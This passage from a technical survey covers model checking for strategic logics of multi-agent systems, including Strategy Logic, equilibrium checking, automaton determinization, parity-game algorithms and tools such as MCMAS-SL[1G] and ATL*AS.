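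∃x∃y [ (∃z (a, z)(b, y)α → (a, x)(b, y)α) ∧ (∃z (a, x)(b, z)β → (a, x)(b, y)β) ]

In the first half, b keeps y while a may switch to any z. If some z would achieve α, then x must already achieve it. The second half applies the same condition to b.

Mogavero and colleagues illustrate the formula with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The police repeatedly question two accomplices, each of whom wants to stay free forever. As long as both stay silent, both remain free and the questioning continues. If only one testifies, that one goes free for good and the other goes to jail. If both testify, both go to jail.

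| What happens | Accomplice 1 | Accomplice 2 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both stay silent forever | free | free | yes |
| both testify in round 1 | jail | jail | yes |
| only accomplice 1 testifies in round 1 | free | jail | yes |
| both stay silent in round 1 and testify in round 2 | jail | jail | no |

The last row is not an equilibrium because either accomplice could have gone free by testifying in round 1. The two rows above it are equilibria because an accomplice whose partner testifies goes to jail whatever it does. ATL* can express that neither accomplice can guarantee its own freedom and that the two together can guarantee freedom for both, but it cannot express whether an arrangement between them would be stable.

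### The price of naming strategies

The model-checking algorithm for Strategy Logic extends the tree method for ATL*. It labels each node of the tree of possible histories with the moves that the strategies x, y and so on choose there, and an automaton reads the labelled tree and checks the goals. To handle ∃x, the algorithm erases the moves of x and makes the automaton guess them. Several copies of the automaton may be at the same node, each checking something different, and all of them must guess the same move. The algorithm therefore has to merge the copies first into a single automaton that does all their checks, which can be exponentially larger. Since ∀x means ¬∃x¬, every switch between ∃ and ∀ can require another merger.

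Mogavero and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable in general. Model checking formulas with k such switches is k-EXPSPACE-hard, which means it can need memory that grows as a tower of k exponentials. Such towers soon exceed any practical limit, since a tower of four 2s is 65,536 and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

Their proof needs only one agent and two states, one where the proposition p is true and one where it is false. The agent chooses the next state at each step, so a strategy amounts to an infinite sequence of true and false values, and quantifying over strategies works like quantifying over propositions in LTL. Sistla, Vardi and Wolper had shown in the 1980s that deciding formulas with such quantifiers takes this much memory. As with ATL*, the worst case can occur even when the model is fixed.

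Laroussinie and Markey chose a smaller extension. In ATL with strategy contexts, agents keep following their current strategies until the formula gives them new ones. The server formula then has the intended meaning, because the server sticks to its policy while each client looks for a way to get access. Model checking is k-EXPTIME-complete for formulas with k nested strategy quantifiers. Two levels, as in the server formula, therefore give the same class as ATL*, and each further level adds an exponential. These bounds already hold with one temporal operator per quantifier, the restriction that makes ATL much easier to check than ATL*. If agents have no memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

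### One goal at a time

The Nash formula combines several goals that share the strategies x and y. In One-Goal Strategy Logic, or SL[1G], each LTL goal must have its own block of quantifiers and one binding for every agent. This restriction excludes the Nash formula but still includes all of ATL*.

SL[1G] can also express things that ATL* cannot. Suppose agents a, b and c each choose 0, 1 or 2 at the same time, and b wants p to be true at the next step. If a plays 0 or 1, b succeeds by copying a. If a plays 2, b succeeds in only three cases:

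| b plays | c must play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (b always fails) |

If b knows the moves of both a and c, it can always succeed. If b knows only a's move and a plays 2, c can defeat every reply. The formula ∀x∃y∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z)Xp, in which b chooses after a but before c, is therefore false. In ATL*, b must choose either before both of the others or after both. Mogavero and colleagues used this structure and a simpler one, which differ on the formula above but agree on every ATL* formula, to prove that SL[1G] is strictly more expressive than ATL*.

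Despite the extra quantifiers, model checking for SL[1G] is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*, and polynomial in the size of the model. This is possible because SL[1G] has a property that Mogavero and colleagues call elementariness. In a formula that starts with ∀x∃y, the strategy y may depend on everything about x, including moves that x would make later or after histories that never happen. In SL[1G], if a suitable y exists, there is also one whose move after each history depends only on what x does along that history. *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (2012) describes this as reducing reasoning about strategies to local reasoning about actions.

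The proof uses a game in which the agents announce their moves at every step in the order of the quantifiers, and the ∃ side wins if the resulting run satisfies the goal. Combining this game with a deterministic parity automaton for the goal gives a parity game, so one of the two sides has a winning plan. If the ∃ side has one, it uses only the history and the moves already announced, as elementariness requires. If the ∀ side has one, it supplies strategies for the ∀ variables that defeat any choice by the ∃ side, so the formula is false.

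The argument needs a single run on which everything depends, and two goals can break it. In the model with one agent and two states, take

∀x∃y ((a, y)Xp ↔ (a, x)XXp)

Here y's first move must match x's second move. The formula is true because y comes after x and may depend on all of it. In a step-by-step game, y would have to make its first move before x made its second, so no plan could always succeed and the game would give the wrong answer.

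*Dependences in Strategy Logic* (2017) proposes changing the meaning of the quantifiers instead of restricting the formulas. Under its "timeline dependences", a strategy may depend on earlier-quantified strategies at the current moment and on all ∀ strategies at strictly earlier moments, but never on future moves. Model checking is then 2EXPTIME-complete for a larger fragment than SL[1G], but some formulas, such as the one above, change their truth value.

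### MCMAS-SL[1G]

Two extensions of MCMAS support parts of Strategy Logic. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) presents a checker that can handle Nash equilibria and statements about knowledge, but only for agents without memory. The checker's main limit was the size of the BDDs. The other extension, MCMAS-SL[1G], gives agents perfect recall and full information. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano (2015), in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, call it the first verification toolkit for ATL*, because every ATL* formula can be written in SL[1G]. For ten years, the way to check ATL* was through SL[1G] with this tool, which Imperial College London's download page, *Extensions for MCMAS*, lists as experimental.

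MCMAS-SL[1G] reads an ISPL model and a list of formulas. As in the ATL* algorithm, it first replaces inner formulas with new propositions. For each remaining formula with an LTL goal ψ, it does the following:

1. It translates ψ into a Büchi automaton and makes that deterministic, using a 2008 procedure by Andreas Morgenstern and Klaus Schneider that suits BDDs better than Safra's trees.
2. It builds the game in which the two sides announce moves in the order of the quantifiers. Once all the moves are known, the model goes to its next state.
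3. It combines the game with the automaton, which waits while the moves come in and reads a new state only when the model has moved.
4. It solves the resulting parity game with an algorithm by Wiesław Zielonka and, if asked, outputs the strategies.

In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the formula ∀x∃y (1, x)(2, y)G(nobody has won) is true because player 2 can copy player 1. While the game is undecided, the arena in step 2 has one position before any announcement, three after player 1's move, and nine after both moves. The worst-case time bound is the same as for ATL*.

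Čermák and colleagues tested the tool on a scheduler that shares one resource among n processes. The scheduler needs a strategy under which no process waits forever, whatever the processes do. In ATL* notation, the formula is

⟨⟨scheduler⟩⟩(G(wait₁ → F¬wait₁) ∧ … ∧ G(waitₙ → F¬waitₙ))

They ran two versions of it on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The basic version builds one deterministic automaton for the whole condition, and the optimized version builds one for each process.

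| Processes | Reachable states | One automaton | Separate automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.09 s | 0.12 s |
| 3 | 21 | 10 s | 6 s |
| 4 | 49 | 10.5 min | 5.6 min |
| 5 | 113 | 8.2 h | 1.7 h |
| 6 | 257 | out of memory | 23.9 h |

The tool took a day to check 257 states, which looks like an effect of the doubly exponential bound. The formula grows with every process, so the usual argument that formulas are short does not apply. When the formula stayed the same size, the tool handled about 100,000 reachable states, roughly a tenth of what MCMAS handled for plain ATL.

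The benchmark is nevertheless a poor example of a hard formula. G(wait → F¬wait) is equivalent to GF¬wait, so the whole condition has the GR(1) form, for which much faster algorithms exist. With separate automata, the tool built the automata for six processes in under 0.01 seconds and spent about 90% of its time solving the game. The day of computing therefore reflects how MCMAS-SL[1G] constructs and solves games in general. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli reported in 2025 that a newer checker took 21 seconds for six processes, though on a variant with one formula per process.

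### Checking equilibria

SL[1G] cannot express Nash equilibria, but checking them is less complex than model checking full Strategy Logic. In a game where every agent has an LTL goal, one can ask whether some equilibrium satisfies a further LTL property φ, or whether all of them do. In the prisoner's dilemma, "both stay free" holds in some equilibria but not in all.

Julian Gutierrez, Paul Harrenstein and Michael Wooldridge showed that both questions are 2EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound comes from synthesis. If a system has the goal ψ and its environment has the goal ¬ψ, then in any equilibrium where ψ is true, the environment cannot make ψ false by switching strategy, so the system's strategy guarantees ψ whatever the environment does. Such an equilibrium therefore exists exactly if ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ is true.

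For the upper bound, it helps to think of an equilibrium as a planned run backed by threats. If an agent whose goal fails on the plan leaves it, all the others join forces to make sure that its goal still fails. (This assumes that agents can see one another's past moves, so that they know who deviated.) An algorithm can proceed as follows:

1. Choose which agents will achieve their goals.
2. For every other agent, solve a parity game to find the positions from which the rest together can keep that agent's goal from coming true.
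3. Look for a run that satisfies φ, achieves exactly the chosen goals, and never gives a losing agent a deviation that leads outside the positions from step 2.
4. If there is no such run, try another choice of agents.

With n agents there are 2ⁿ choices and at most n games for each, which adds little to the doubly exponential time that the deterministic automata require. The threats explain the last row of the dilemma table. In round 1 an accomplice can escape to permanent freedom, where no later punishment can reach it.

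In 2018 Gutierrez, Wooldridge, Muhammad Najib and Giuseppe Perelli released EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. Users describe the agents in SRML, a simplified version of MOCHA's input language, and give each agent an LTL goal. EVE turns the goals into deterministic parity automata and solves the resulting games to decide whether an equilibrium exists and whether some or all equilibria satisfy a given property.

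As in ATL*, the doubly exponential complexity comes from the formulas. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies subgame-perfect equilibria in games where each player's goal is already a parity condition on the states. The strategies in such an equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, so no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. Deciding whether one exists with given results for the players is NP-complete.

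## Better automata and faster game solvers (2005–2026)

Model checking ATL* takes two computationally demanding steps, first turning the path formula into a deterministic automaton and then solving the parity game that the automaton forms with the model. Researchers have improved both since 2005. Better automata have made the larger difference in practice, while better game solvers have removed the formula's length from the exponent on the model's size in the complexity bound.

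### The trouble with Safra's trees

For years, Safra's construction was the standard way to make a nondeterministic automaton deterministic. Filiot and colleagues give two reasons why it was hard to implement. First, its states are trees, and nobody knew a compact data structure for large collections of them. Even BDDs are a poor fit, because the trees gain, lose and merge nodes at every step. Second, the last stage was a game with a Rabin condition, and deciding who wins a Rabin game is NP-complete.

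In 2005 Kupferman and Vardi showed how to decide realizability without building Safra's trees, although their correctness proof still relied on his result. Barbara Jobstmann and Roderick Bloem implemented the method in a tool called Lily. Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner simplified the method in 2007, and Filiot and colleagues then developed a version that needs little more than counters.

### Counting instead of determinizing

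The method starts with a Büchi automaton for ¬ψ. A run satisfies ψ exactly if every sequence of guesses on that run visits accepting states only finitely often. With this acceptance condition, the same automaton is a universal co-Büchi automaton for ψ.

"Only finitely often" is still awkward in a game, because no finite part of a run can violate it. Filiot and colleagues therefore replace it with "at most K times" for a fixed number K. Every violation then shows up after finitely many steps, so the coalition only has to avoid the violating positions for ever. The ATL algorithm for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G solves games of this kind. For each state of the original automaton, the deterministic automaton keeps a counter, which holds the largest number of accepting visits on any sequence of guesses that ends in that state.

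If the coalition can win the original game, it can also win with at most K visits to accepting states, provided K is large enough. Suppose the coalition has a winning strategy with m memory states and the automaton has n states. In the graph that combines the two, no reachable cycle contains an accepting state, because a run could repeat that cycle forever and violate ψ. Each path from the start therefore visits any accepting node at most once, and the graph has at most 2mn nodes when the two sides take turns. By Safra's construction, m need not exceed n^(2n+2) + 1, so K = 2n(n^(2n+2) + 1) is always enough.

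Filiot and colleagues illustrate the method with G(req → XF grant), which requires a grant at some step after every request. In each round the server first decides whether to grant, and then the client decides whether to make a request. The automaton for the negation waits until a request arrives, guesses that no grant will ever follow, and visits an accepting state at each later step without a grant. Its counter therefore records how many chances the server has missed since the oldest unanswered request. For K = 1 the game looks like this:

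| Chances missed so far | If the server grants | If the server does not grant |
|---|---|---|
| no open request | no open request, or 0 if the client makes one | no open request, or 0 if the client makes one |
| 0 | no open request, or 0 if the client makes one | 1 |
| 1 | no open request, or 0 if the client makes one | 2, and the server loses |

The server wins by granting whenever its counter is 1. It can even win with K = 0, by granting at the first chance. For this five-state automaton, the formula above gives a K of about 2.4 billion.

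That gap is why the method works in practice. The program tries K = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops as soon as the coalition wins. If the coalition cannot win, no value of K will succeed, so the program also solves a second series of games in parallel, in which the environment tries to enforce ¬ψ. One of the two sides can always win, so one of the two series ends. In all the experiments Filiot and colleagues ran, it ended at a bound below 3.

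They also save memory by comparing positions. If the coalition can win from a position, it can also win from any position whose counters are all equal or lower, so the program only needs to store the highest winning positions. In the table, it can store "1" in place of all three rows. With several counters, winning positions such as (2, 0) and (0, 2) may be incomparable, so the program stores both. A set of incomparable positions is called an antichain.

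A third technique speeds up work on long specifications, which are usually lists of separate requirements joined by "and". In a game where the coalition only has to avoid bad positions, each position has a complete list of safe moves, and any strategy that uses only those moves wins. The program can compute this list for each requirement separately, delete all other moves, and only then combine the games. Parity games have no such list, because a server that must issue grants infinitely often may safely delay at any particular step, but not at every step. With this method, the group's tool Acacia handled formulas several pages long.

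None of this lowers the worst-case complexity. The automaton can have 2^O(|ψ|) states, the required K can be doubly exponential, and there can be up to (K + 2)^n counter settings, which is also doubly exponential. For an ATL* formula, the positions would also have to include the state of the model, and K would grow with the model.

### Automata that guess only once

The counters avoid deterministic parity automata, but another line of work made those automata easier to build. It uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have two parts. The automaton may guess in the first part and during the jump to the second. The second part is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, and the automaton never leaves it. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis had introduced these automata for checking probabilistic systems. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *From linear temporal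 logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata*, showed that they can also be used to solve games.

One example is an automaton for the formula FGa ∨ FGb, on inputs where exactly one of a and b is true at each step. The automaton waits in its first part, and at some step it may jump to state A, guessing that only a will occur from then on, or to state B, guessing the same for b. The guess fails as soon as the other letter occurs.

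To make this deterministic, the new automaton tries every bet and keeps the surviving ones in a list, oldest first. When a new bet ends up in the same state as an older one, the list keeps only the older. Each step gets a priority by the following rules:

- If the bet at place i in the list makes an accepting step, the step gets priority 2i.
- If the bet at place i fails or merges with an older one, it gets 2i − 1.
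- If several of these happen at once, the lowest number counts.
- If none of them happens, the step gets an odd number higher than all the others, which is 5 here.

As before, a run is accepting if the lowest priority that recurs for ever is even. For this formula three lists are enough.

| Current list | After a step with a | After a step with b |
|---|---|---|
| empty | A, priority 5 | B, priority 5 |
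| A | A, priority 2 | B, priority 1 |
| B | A, priority 1 | B, priority 2 |

On the run a, a, b, b, b and so on, the priorities are 5, 2, 1, 2, 2, and then 2 forever, so the automaton accepts. If a and b alternate forever, priority 1 keeps coming back and the automaton rejects. In general, a correct bet eventually settles at some place i, because bets can only move up the list. From then on it produces priority 2i again and again, and no older bet fails, so no lower odd priority appears.

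A list is much simpler than one of Safra's trees, but there is a catch. The limit-deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can already have doubly exponentially many states, and lists of those states could be triply exponential in number. Esparza and colleagues get around this by using the fact that each state carries an LTL formula, which describes the runs the automaton would accept from there. If the older bets on a list already cover every run that a younger one could accept, the younger one is redundant and the construction drops it. The lists then have length at most 2^O(|ψ|), which gives

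(2^(2^O(|ψ|)))^(2^O(|ψ|)) = 2^(2^O(|ψ|))

lists. This matches the lower bound of Kupferman and Rosenberg, so no translation can do better in the worst case.

### How large the automata turn out to be

Esparza and colleagues then compared seven ways of producing deterministic parity automata. They counted states and priorities but did not measure running time. The choice of method made little difference on the first test set, which contained formulas for properties that engineers commonly need, such as "p stays true between q and r", and their negations. The median automaton had four states for every method, and the geometric mean was 3.9 for Spot's translator, which includes an optimised version of Safra's construction, and 4.0 for the best version of the new route.

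The second set consisted of families of formulas that grow with a parameter, and the methods differ widely on these. In the table, nbadet is another determinization tool related to Safra's construction. Each row shows results for the formula or its negation, whichever produced the wider spread between the methods.

| Condition | Spot | nbadet | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF a₅ | 5 | 472 | 5 |
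| (GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF a₄) → GF b | 91 | 241 | 4 |
| (GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF a₄) ↔ GF b | 189 | 1,562 | 20 |
| (GF a₁ ∨ FG a₂) ∧ … ∧ (GF a₄ ∨ FG a₅) | 2,937 | 3,220 | 24 |

The condition in the first row comes from the scheduler benchmark for MCMAS-SL[1G], with five processes. Five states suffice because the automaton can wait for the five events in rotation. The second row is a GR(1) condition with four assumptions and one guarantee. Neither condition needs an automaton of anywhere near doubly exponential size, and if a tool produces hundreds of states for them, the excess comes from its method.

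Part of the advantage comes from combining methods. The best version of the new route uses special constructions for simple classes of formulas. It also translates both ψ and ¬ψ and keeps the smaller result, which works because adding one to every priority turns a deterministic parity automaton for ¬ψ into one for ψ. Without these additions, the new route had a smaller geometric mean than Spot on the second set, but Spot did better on the first.

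### Parity games in quasi-polynomial time

The other step is solving the game, which takes the classical algorithms time N^O(d) for a game with N positions and d priorities. In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found an algorithm that takes N^O(log d). This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With hidden constants set to 1, the bound for a game with a million positions and 1,000 priorities drops from 10^6000 steps to about 10^60. Computational Complexity (2024) calls the result surprising and notes that it also gives quasi-polynomial model checking for the μ-calculus.

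The algorithm turns the parity game into a game of reaching a target. The coalition wins the parity game exactly if it can force the play through N + 1 positions such that, from each one to the next, the lowest priority is even. If the coalition wins a play, the lowest recurring priority is even, and the visits to it eventually supply these positions. If the opponents can win, they have a memoryless winning strategy, under which no play contains a loop whose lowest priority is even. The coalition then cannot force the N + 1 positions, because two of them would be the same and the play between those two would be such a loop.

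Keeping the whole list would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a short record with about log N entries, one for partial lists of each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each entry is a single priority. Two partial lists of the same length combine into one of twice the length, like a carry in binary addition. With d possible values per entry, there are about d^(log N) possible records, which equals N^(log d).

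The bound is even better when there are few priorities. The entries in use are always in order of size, which rules out most combinations. Calude and colleagues showed that if d is at most log₂ N, solving the game takes polynomial time, O(N⁵).

### What this does for ATL*

The games that come from ATL* formulas fall into this favourable case. Choose a constant c such that the deterministic automaton for ψ has at most 2^(2^(c|ψ|)) states and at most 2^(c|ψ|) priorities. If |S| counts the transitions of the model, the product game has, up to a constant factor, at most

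N = |S| · 2^(2^(c|ψ|))

positions. The logarithm of N is log₂|S| + 2^(c|ψ|), which is at least the number of priorities. (If the real automaton is smaller than the worst case, the argument still works, because unused positions can pad the game to size N.) The time for one quantifier is therefore

O(N⁵) = O(|S|⁵ · 2^(5 · 2^(c|ψ|))) = |S|⁵ · 2^(2^O(|ψ|)).

The 2002 bound was |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)). Both bounds are doubly exponential in the formula, but they grow at very different rates as the model gets larger. The next table shows how much each bound grows when the model doubles in size, if the exponent in the old bound is exactly 2^|ψ|.

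| Length of the formula | Old bound grows by a factor of | New bound grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 32 |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 32 |

Schewe's objection that "polynomial in the model" meant a polynomial of exponential degree no longer applies. The running time is now a factor for the formula multiplied by a factor for the model, as it is for LTL. Lichtenstein and Pnueli's argument that model checking is practical for short formulas and large models therefore applies to ATL* again, but the formulas must be very short because their factor is doubly exponential.

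Marcin Jurdziński and Ranko Lazić soon found an algorithm that uses much less memory. When the game has few priorities, the algorithm's running time is roughly the number of moves times N^2.38. This lowers the exponent on |S| for ATL* model checking from 5 to about 3.4.

These algorithms have had little effect on software. When Tom van Dijk compared parity game solvers in his tool Oink, the quasi-polynomial ones were the slowest on the games people solve in practice, even though the older methods have worse bounds.

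### Is there a polynomial algorithm?

Parity games belong to both NP and co-NP, because a memoryless winning strategy for either player is a short proof of victory that can be checked quickly. Problems of this sort often turn out to have polynomial algorithms. Van Dijk (2024), in *Reproducing parity game algorithms with Oink*, reports that researchers expect one for parity games too, but that nobody had found it. Most of the known quasi-polynomial algorithms share a structure that has been proven to rule out polynomial running time.

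In *Attractors Is All You Need* (November 2025), van der Heijden announced an algorithm that takes O(n²(n + m)) time for a game with n positions and m moves. The algorithm looks for a smallest dominion, a set of positions where one player can win without ever leaving the set. It removes the dominion, together with the positions from which that player can force the play into it, and repeats the process on what remains. Each round removes at least one position, so there are at most n rounds, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the search in each round finds a dominion in polynomial time. Van der Heijden says a new kind of backward search guarantees this.

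The field has not adopted the result. In an October 2026 paper on games that end at the first loop, Żyndul still places ordinary parity games in NP ∩ co-NP and mentions no polynomial algorithm. A year of silence is weak evidence of an error, but a correct algorithm this simple for such a well-known problem would probably have spread by now.

If the algorithm is nevertheless correct, it would lower the exponent on the model from about 3.4 to 3. The number of positions and moves in the product game grows at most linearly with the model, so a cubic algorithm would check a quantifier in time |S|³ · 2^(2^O(|ψ|)). The doubly exponential factor would remain because a polynomial algorithm still has to read a game of doubly exponential size. By the time hierarchy theorem, no method that avoids the game could remove this factor in general either. A polynomial algorithm would matter far more for the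 μ-calculus, where the number of priorities can be large compared with the game.

The AI results of autumn 2026 raise the question of whether even that is safe. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, highlights results including a proof of the unique games conjecture and a faster way to multiply matrices, and adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. None of the results he highlights concerns parity games. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Under that hypothesis, deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. Many lower bounds in computer science depended on it.

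These results overturned bounds that researchers had only assumed, whereas the lower bound for ATL* is proved. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) doubts that the algorithm behind the refutation will help with practical instances and predicts that it will never beat the search method in today's solvers for such formulas.

### Strix and the synthesis competition

The best evidence of what the better automata achieve comes from synthesis tools, which solve the same kind of game without a separate model. Strix, which uses the translation through limit-deterministic automata, won the LTL synthesis tracks of the Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP) in 2018 and 2019. A rival tool, ltlsynt, comes with Spot and determinizes a Büchi automaton instead.

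Strix constructs the automaton and the game together, one position at a time, and only for positions that a play can reach. It can stop as soon as the explored part contains a winning strategy for one of the players, so the order of exploration matters a great deal. The LTL formulas attached to the states also describe what each side still has to achieve, which lets Strix start with the positions that look most promising. SemML, which won the realizability tracks in 2024, uses machine learning to choose which positions to explore first.

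Building the game on demand helps only if a small part of it decides the outcome. In the memory game with n-bit words, every winning strategy needs at least 2^(2^n) memory states, so a tool that writes out its strategy state by state will fail at about n = 5, however well it explores the game. In ATL* model checking, the model can make the game harder to solve by multiplying the number of positions, or easier by limiting what the agents can do and which automaton states a run can reach.

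## Finite executions and a dedicated ATL* checker (2018–2026)

The automata and games in ATL* model checking are hard to build and solve because they deal with infinite runs. But many interactions between agents end, such as chess games, auctions and negotiations. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) defines a semantics of ATL* for such systems, under which a model checker needs only ordinary finite automata.

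### Runs that end

A designer marks some states of the game structure as final. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if coalition A has strategies under which every finite run that ends in a final state satisfies ψ. If a run passes through several final states, the part of the run up to each one must satisfy ψ. In one of the chess examples, the final states are the positions in which a king is in check, and ⟨⟨Black⟩⟩GF queen means that Black can make sure its queen is still on the board whenever check occurs.

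A finite run has no long-run behaviour, so GFp and FGp both mean that p is true in the last state. The server requirement FG ¬req ∨ GF grant therefore holds exactly when the last state contains a grant or no request.

To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Translate ψ into a nondeterministic finite automaton, which has at most 2^O(|ψ|) states.
2. Make it deterministic by tracking the set of states it could currently be in. There are at most 2^(2^O(|ψ|)) such sets.
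3. Combine the deterministic automaton with the model.
4. Mark a pair as unsafe if its model state is final and its automaton state is not accepting.
5. Find the pairs from which the coalition can avoid unsafe pairs forever. This is the ATL search for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G.

We can add a door from the hall to the street in the example of the robot in a building with a hall and two rooms. The street is the only final state, and the robot cannot return from it. The goal is Fp ∧ Fq, a visit to both rooms. The automaton has four states, which record the rooms visited so far. Three pairs are unsafe, those in which the robot is in the street but has missed at least one room. The search removes no further pairs, because in the hall the robot can always choose a room over the door, so the formula is true.

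The formula is also true vacuously, because a robot that never leaves the building produces no finished run and so cannot violate it. For the same reason, even ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩false is true in this model. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that on finite runs this formula means only that the coalition can avoid finishing. A designer who wants the robot to finish can add a step counter to the model and make the last step final. With a limit of three steps, the robot can still visit both rooms by going left, back and right, but with a limit of two it cannot, and the original formula is false.

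### The same class with simpler machinery

Finite runs do not change the complexity class of model checking for CTL, CTL*, ATL or ATL*, so ATL* stays 2EXPTIME-complete. The lower bound for ATL* again comes from synthesis, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Vardi proved 2EXPTIME-complete for finite runs in 2015. The structure in the reduction again has constant size. Finite runs do not help in the worst case because a coalition can still need a very large memory, as in the memory game with n-bit words, which ends after finitely many steps but requires 2^(2^n) memory states.

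The finite version is easier in practice for three reasons. First, determinization is far simpler because it doesn't need Safra's trees. A nine-state automaton produces at most 2^9 = 512 sets of states, whereas the nine-state Büchi automaton in the 2005 experiment grew to more than a million states. Second, the resulting automaton is easy to minimize. Every deterministic finite automaton has a unique smallest equivalent, which a program can find quickly, whereas Schewe proved in 2010 that minimizing deterministic parity automata is NP-complete. Third, the game has no priorities, and a program can solve it in time linear in its size. For a fixed formula, the running time is therefore linear in the number of transitions, while the best established parity-game algorithms have an exponent of about 3.4.

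### ATL*AS and an earlier tool

In October 2025 Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli presented ATL*AS, which checks ATL* over both finite and infinite runs. They call it the first tool for ATL*, since MCMAS-SL[1G] handles ATL* only as part of a larger logic. But MCMAS-ACGS, which Zhang, Song and Chen presented in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2019), is arguably an earlier ATL* tool. It translates ATL* formulas into parity games. In its models, the designer specifies for each agent whether it sees the whole state and whether it remembers the past. If all agents do both, the formulas have the same meaning as in ordinary ATL*.

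Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on a game in which three workers attack and defend castles. By their formula, the model has 8,000 × 4^3 = 512,000 states. Checking whether two workers can defeat the third worker's castle took about 20 seconds when all agents had full sight and memory. It took about two hours when the third worker had neither full sight nor full memory, because the game then had to track the moves to which that worker had already committed. All the strategic goals in these tests have a single temporal operator, so they can be written in ATL, and the tests do not show how the tool performs on long path formulas.

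ATL*AS reads models in ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, and stores them as BDDs. It replaces inner quantified formulas with new propositions, as usual, and then handles each remaining formula in one of two ways:

- **Finite runs.** Three programs that translate temporal formulas into finite automata (Lisa2, Lydia and LTLf2DFA) run side by side. ATL*AS takes the automaton from whichever finishes first, combines it with the model and solves the safety game.
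- **Infinite runs.** A program called Rabinizer 4 produces a deterministic parity automaton by the route through limit-deterministic automata. ATL*AS builds the parity game from it and solves the game with a quasi-polynomial algorithm that works on whole sets of positions.

For infinite executions, Rabinizer puts priorities on transitions, but the game needs them on states. The Spot library usually converts them. When Spot fails, ATL*AS gives each state the priority of the transition leading into it. This is correct only if ATL*AS makes a separate copy of a state for each priority among its incoming transitions, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli do not say whether it does.

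They also implemented the tree-automaton algorithm from the 2002 journal paper for comparison. It took seven hours on a simple counter with only 11 values, mostly spent transforming automata to decide whether the product accepts any tree. The 2002 algorithm established the complexity class, but the parity-game algorithm is the more practical one to run.

### Larger models and longer formulas

Most of the tests use a counter shared by two agents, A and B. Each agent can add one to the counter or wait, and in the finite version the run ends after a fixed number of steps. All measurements come from a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

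Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli varied the size of the model and checked whether A can bring the counter to its maximum, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F max, on finite runs. A version of the tool that lists every state slowed sharply beyond 100,000 states and took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000. The BDD version handled over three million states in under an hour and a half, and its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states.

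These times are weak evidence about the complexity of ATL*, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F max is an ATL formula. With four combinations of moves in each state, the 500,000-state model has about two million transitions, and a linear-time ATL search should take seconds. The explicit version takes 27 hours because it writes out the whole product and searches it again in every round.

The length of the formula matters in their other experiment, which uses a fixed model of about 1,000 states and the formula

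⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩(Fp₁ ∧ X(Fp₂ ∧ X(Fp₃ ∧ … ∧ X(Fpₙ))))

where pᵢ is true when the counter equals i. Up to n = 11, the running time grew linearly. From n = 12 it grew exponentially, and almost all of it went into building the automaton. The last success was n = 18. From n = 19 on, all three translators ran out of resources. Running them side by side helped a little, since failure would otherwise have come at n = 17.

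This happens because the formula requires each pᵢ to occur at least i − 1 steps after the start. A deterministic automaton must remember which of the n events it has already seen, so it needs a state for every subset of them. Including the states for shorter histories, the smallest automaton has 3·2^(n−1) − 1 states.

| n | Symbols in the path formula | States of the smallest deterministic automaton | Outcome |
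|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42 | 3,071 | last point of linear growth |
| 12 | 46 | 6,143 | exponential growth begins |
| 18 | 70 | 393,215 | last success |
| 19 | 74 | 786,431 | no automaton |

The growth is therefore only singly exponential, and the tool reached 70 symbols, a length at which the worst-case bound would be far too large to be practical. Formula length was still the limit, even though the model was so small that the search was trivial. Simplifying the model, the usual remedy, would not have helped, because the translators work on the formula before the model is used.

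The experiment also has no opponent, because A and B are the only agents in the model. Together they need to find just one suitable run, so a checker could search for it with the nondeterministic automaton, as CTL* checkers do, and skip the determinization that caused the failures. ATL*AS determinizes anyway because it uses the same procedure for every coalition.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli repeated both experiments on infinite runs, where the parity-game version was often slower by several orders of magnitude. They attribute the gap to the automata, which tend to stay large for infinite runs even with optimized translators. That explanation is plausible in general, but it does not fit this formula, which requires every pᵢ to occur after finitely many steps. Its smallest deterministic automaton for infinite runs has exactly as many states as the one for finite runs, so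 the difference here must come from the translators and from setting up and solving a parity game. The models also differ, because the infinite version of the counter has no step limit.

### The scheduler benchmark again

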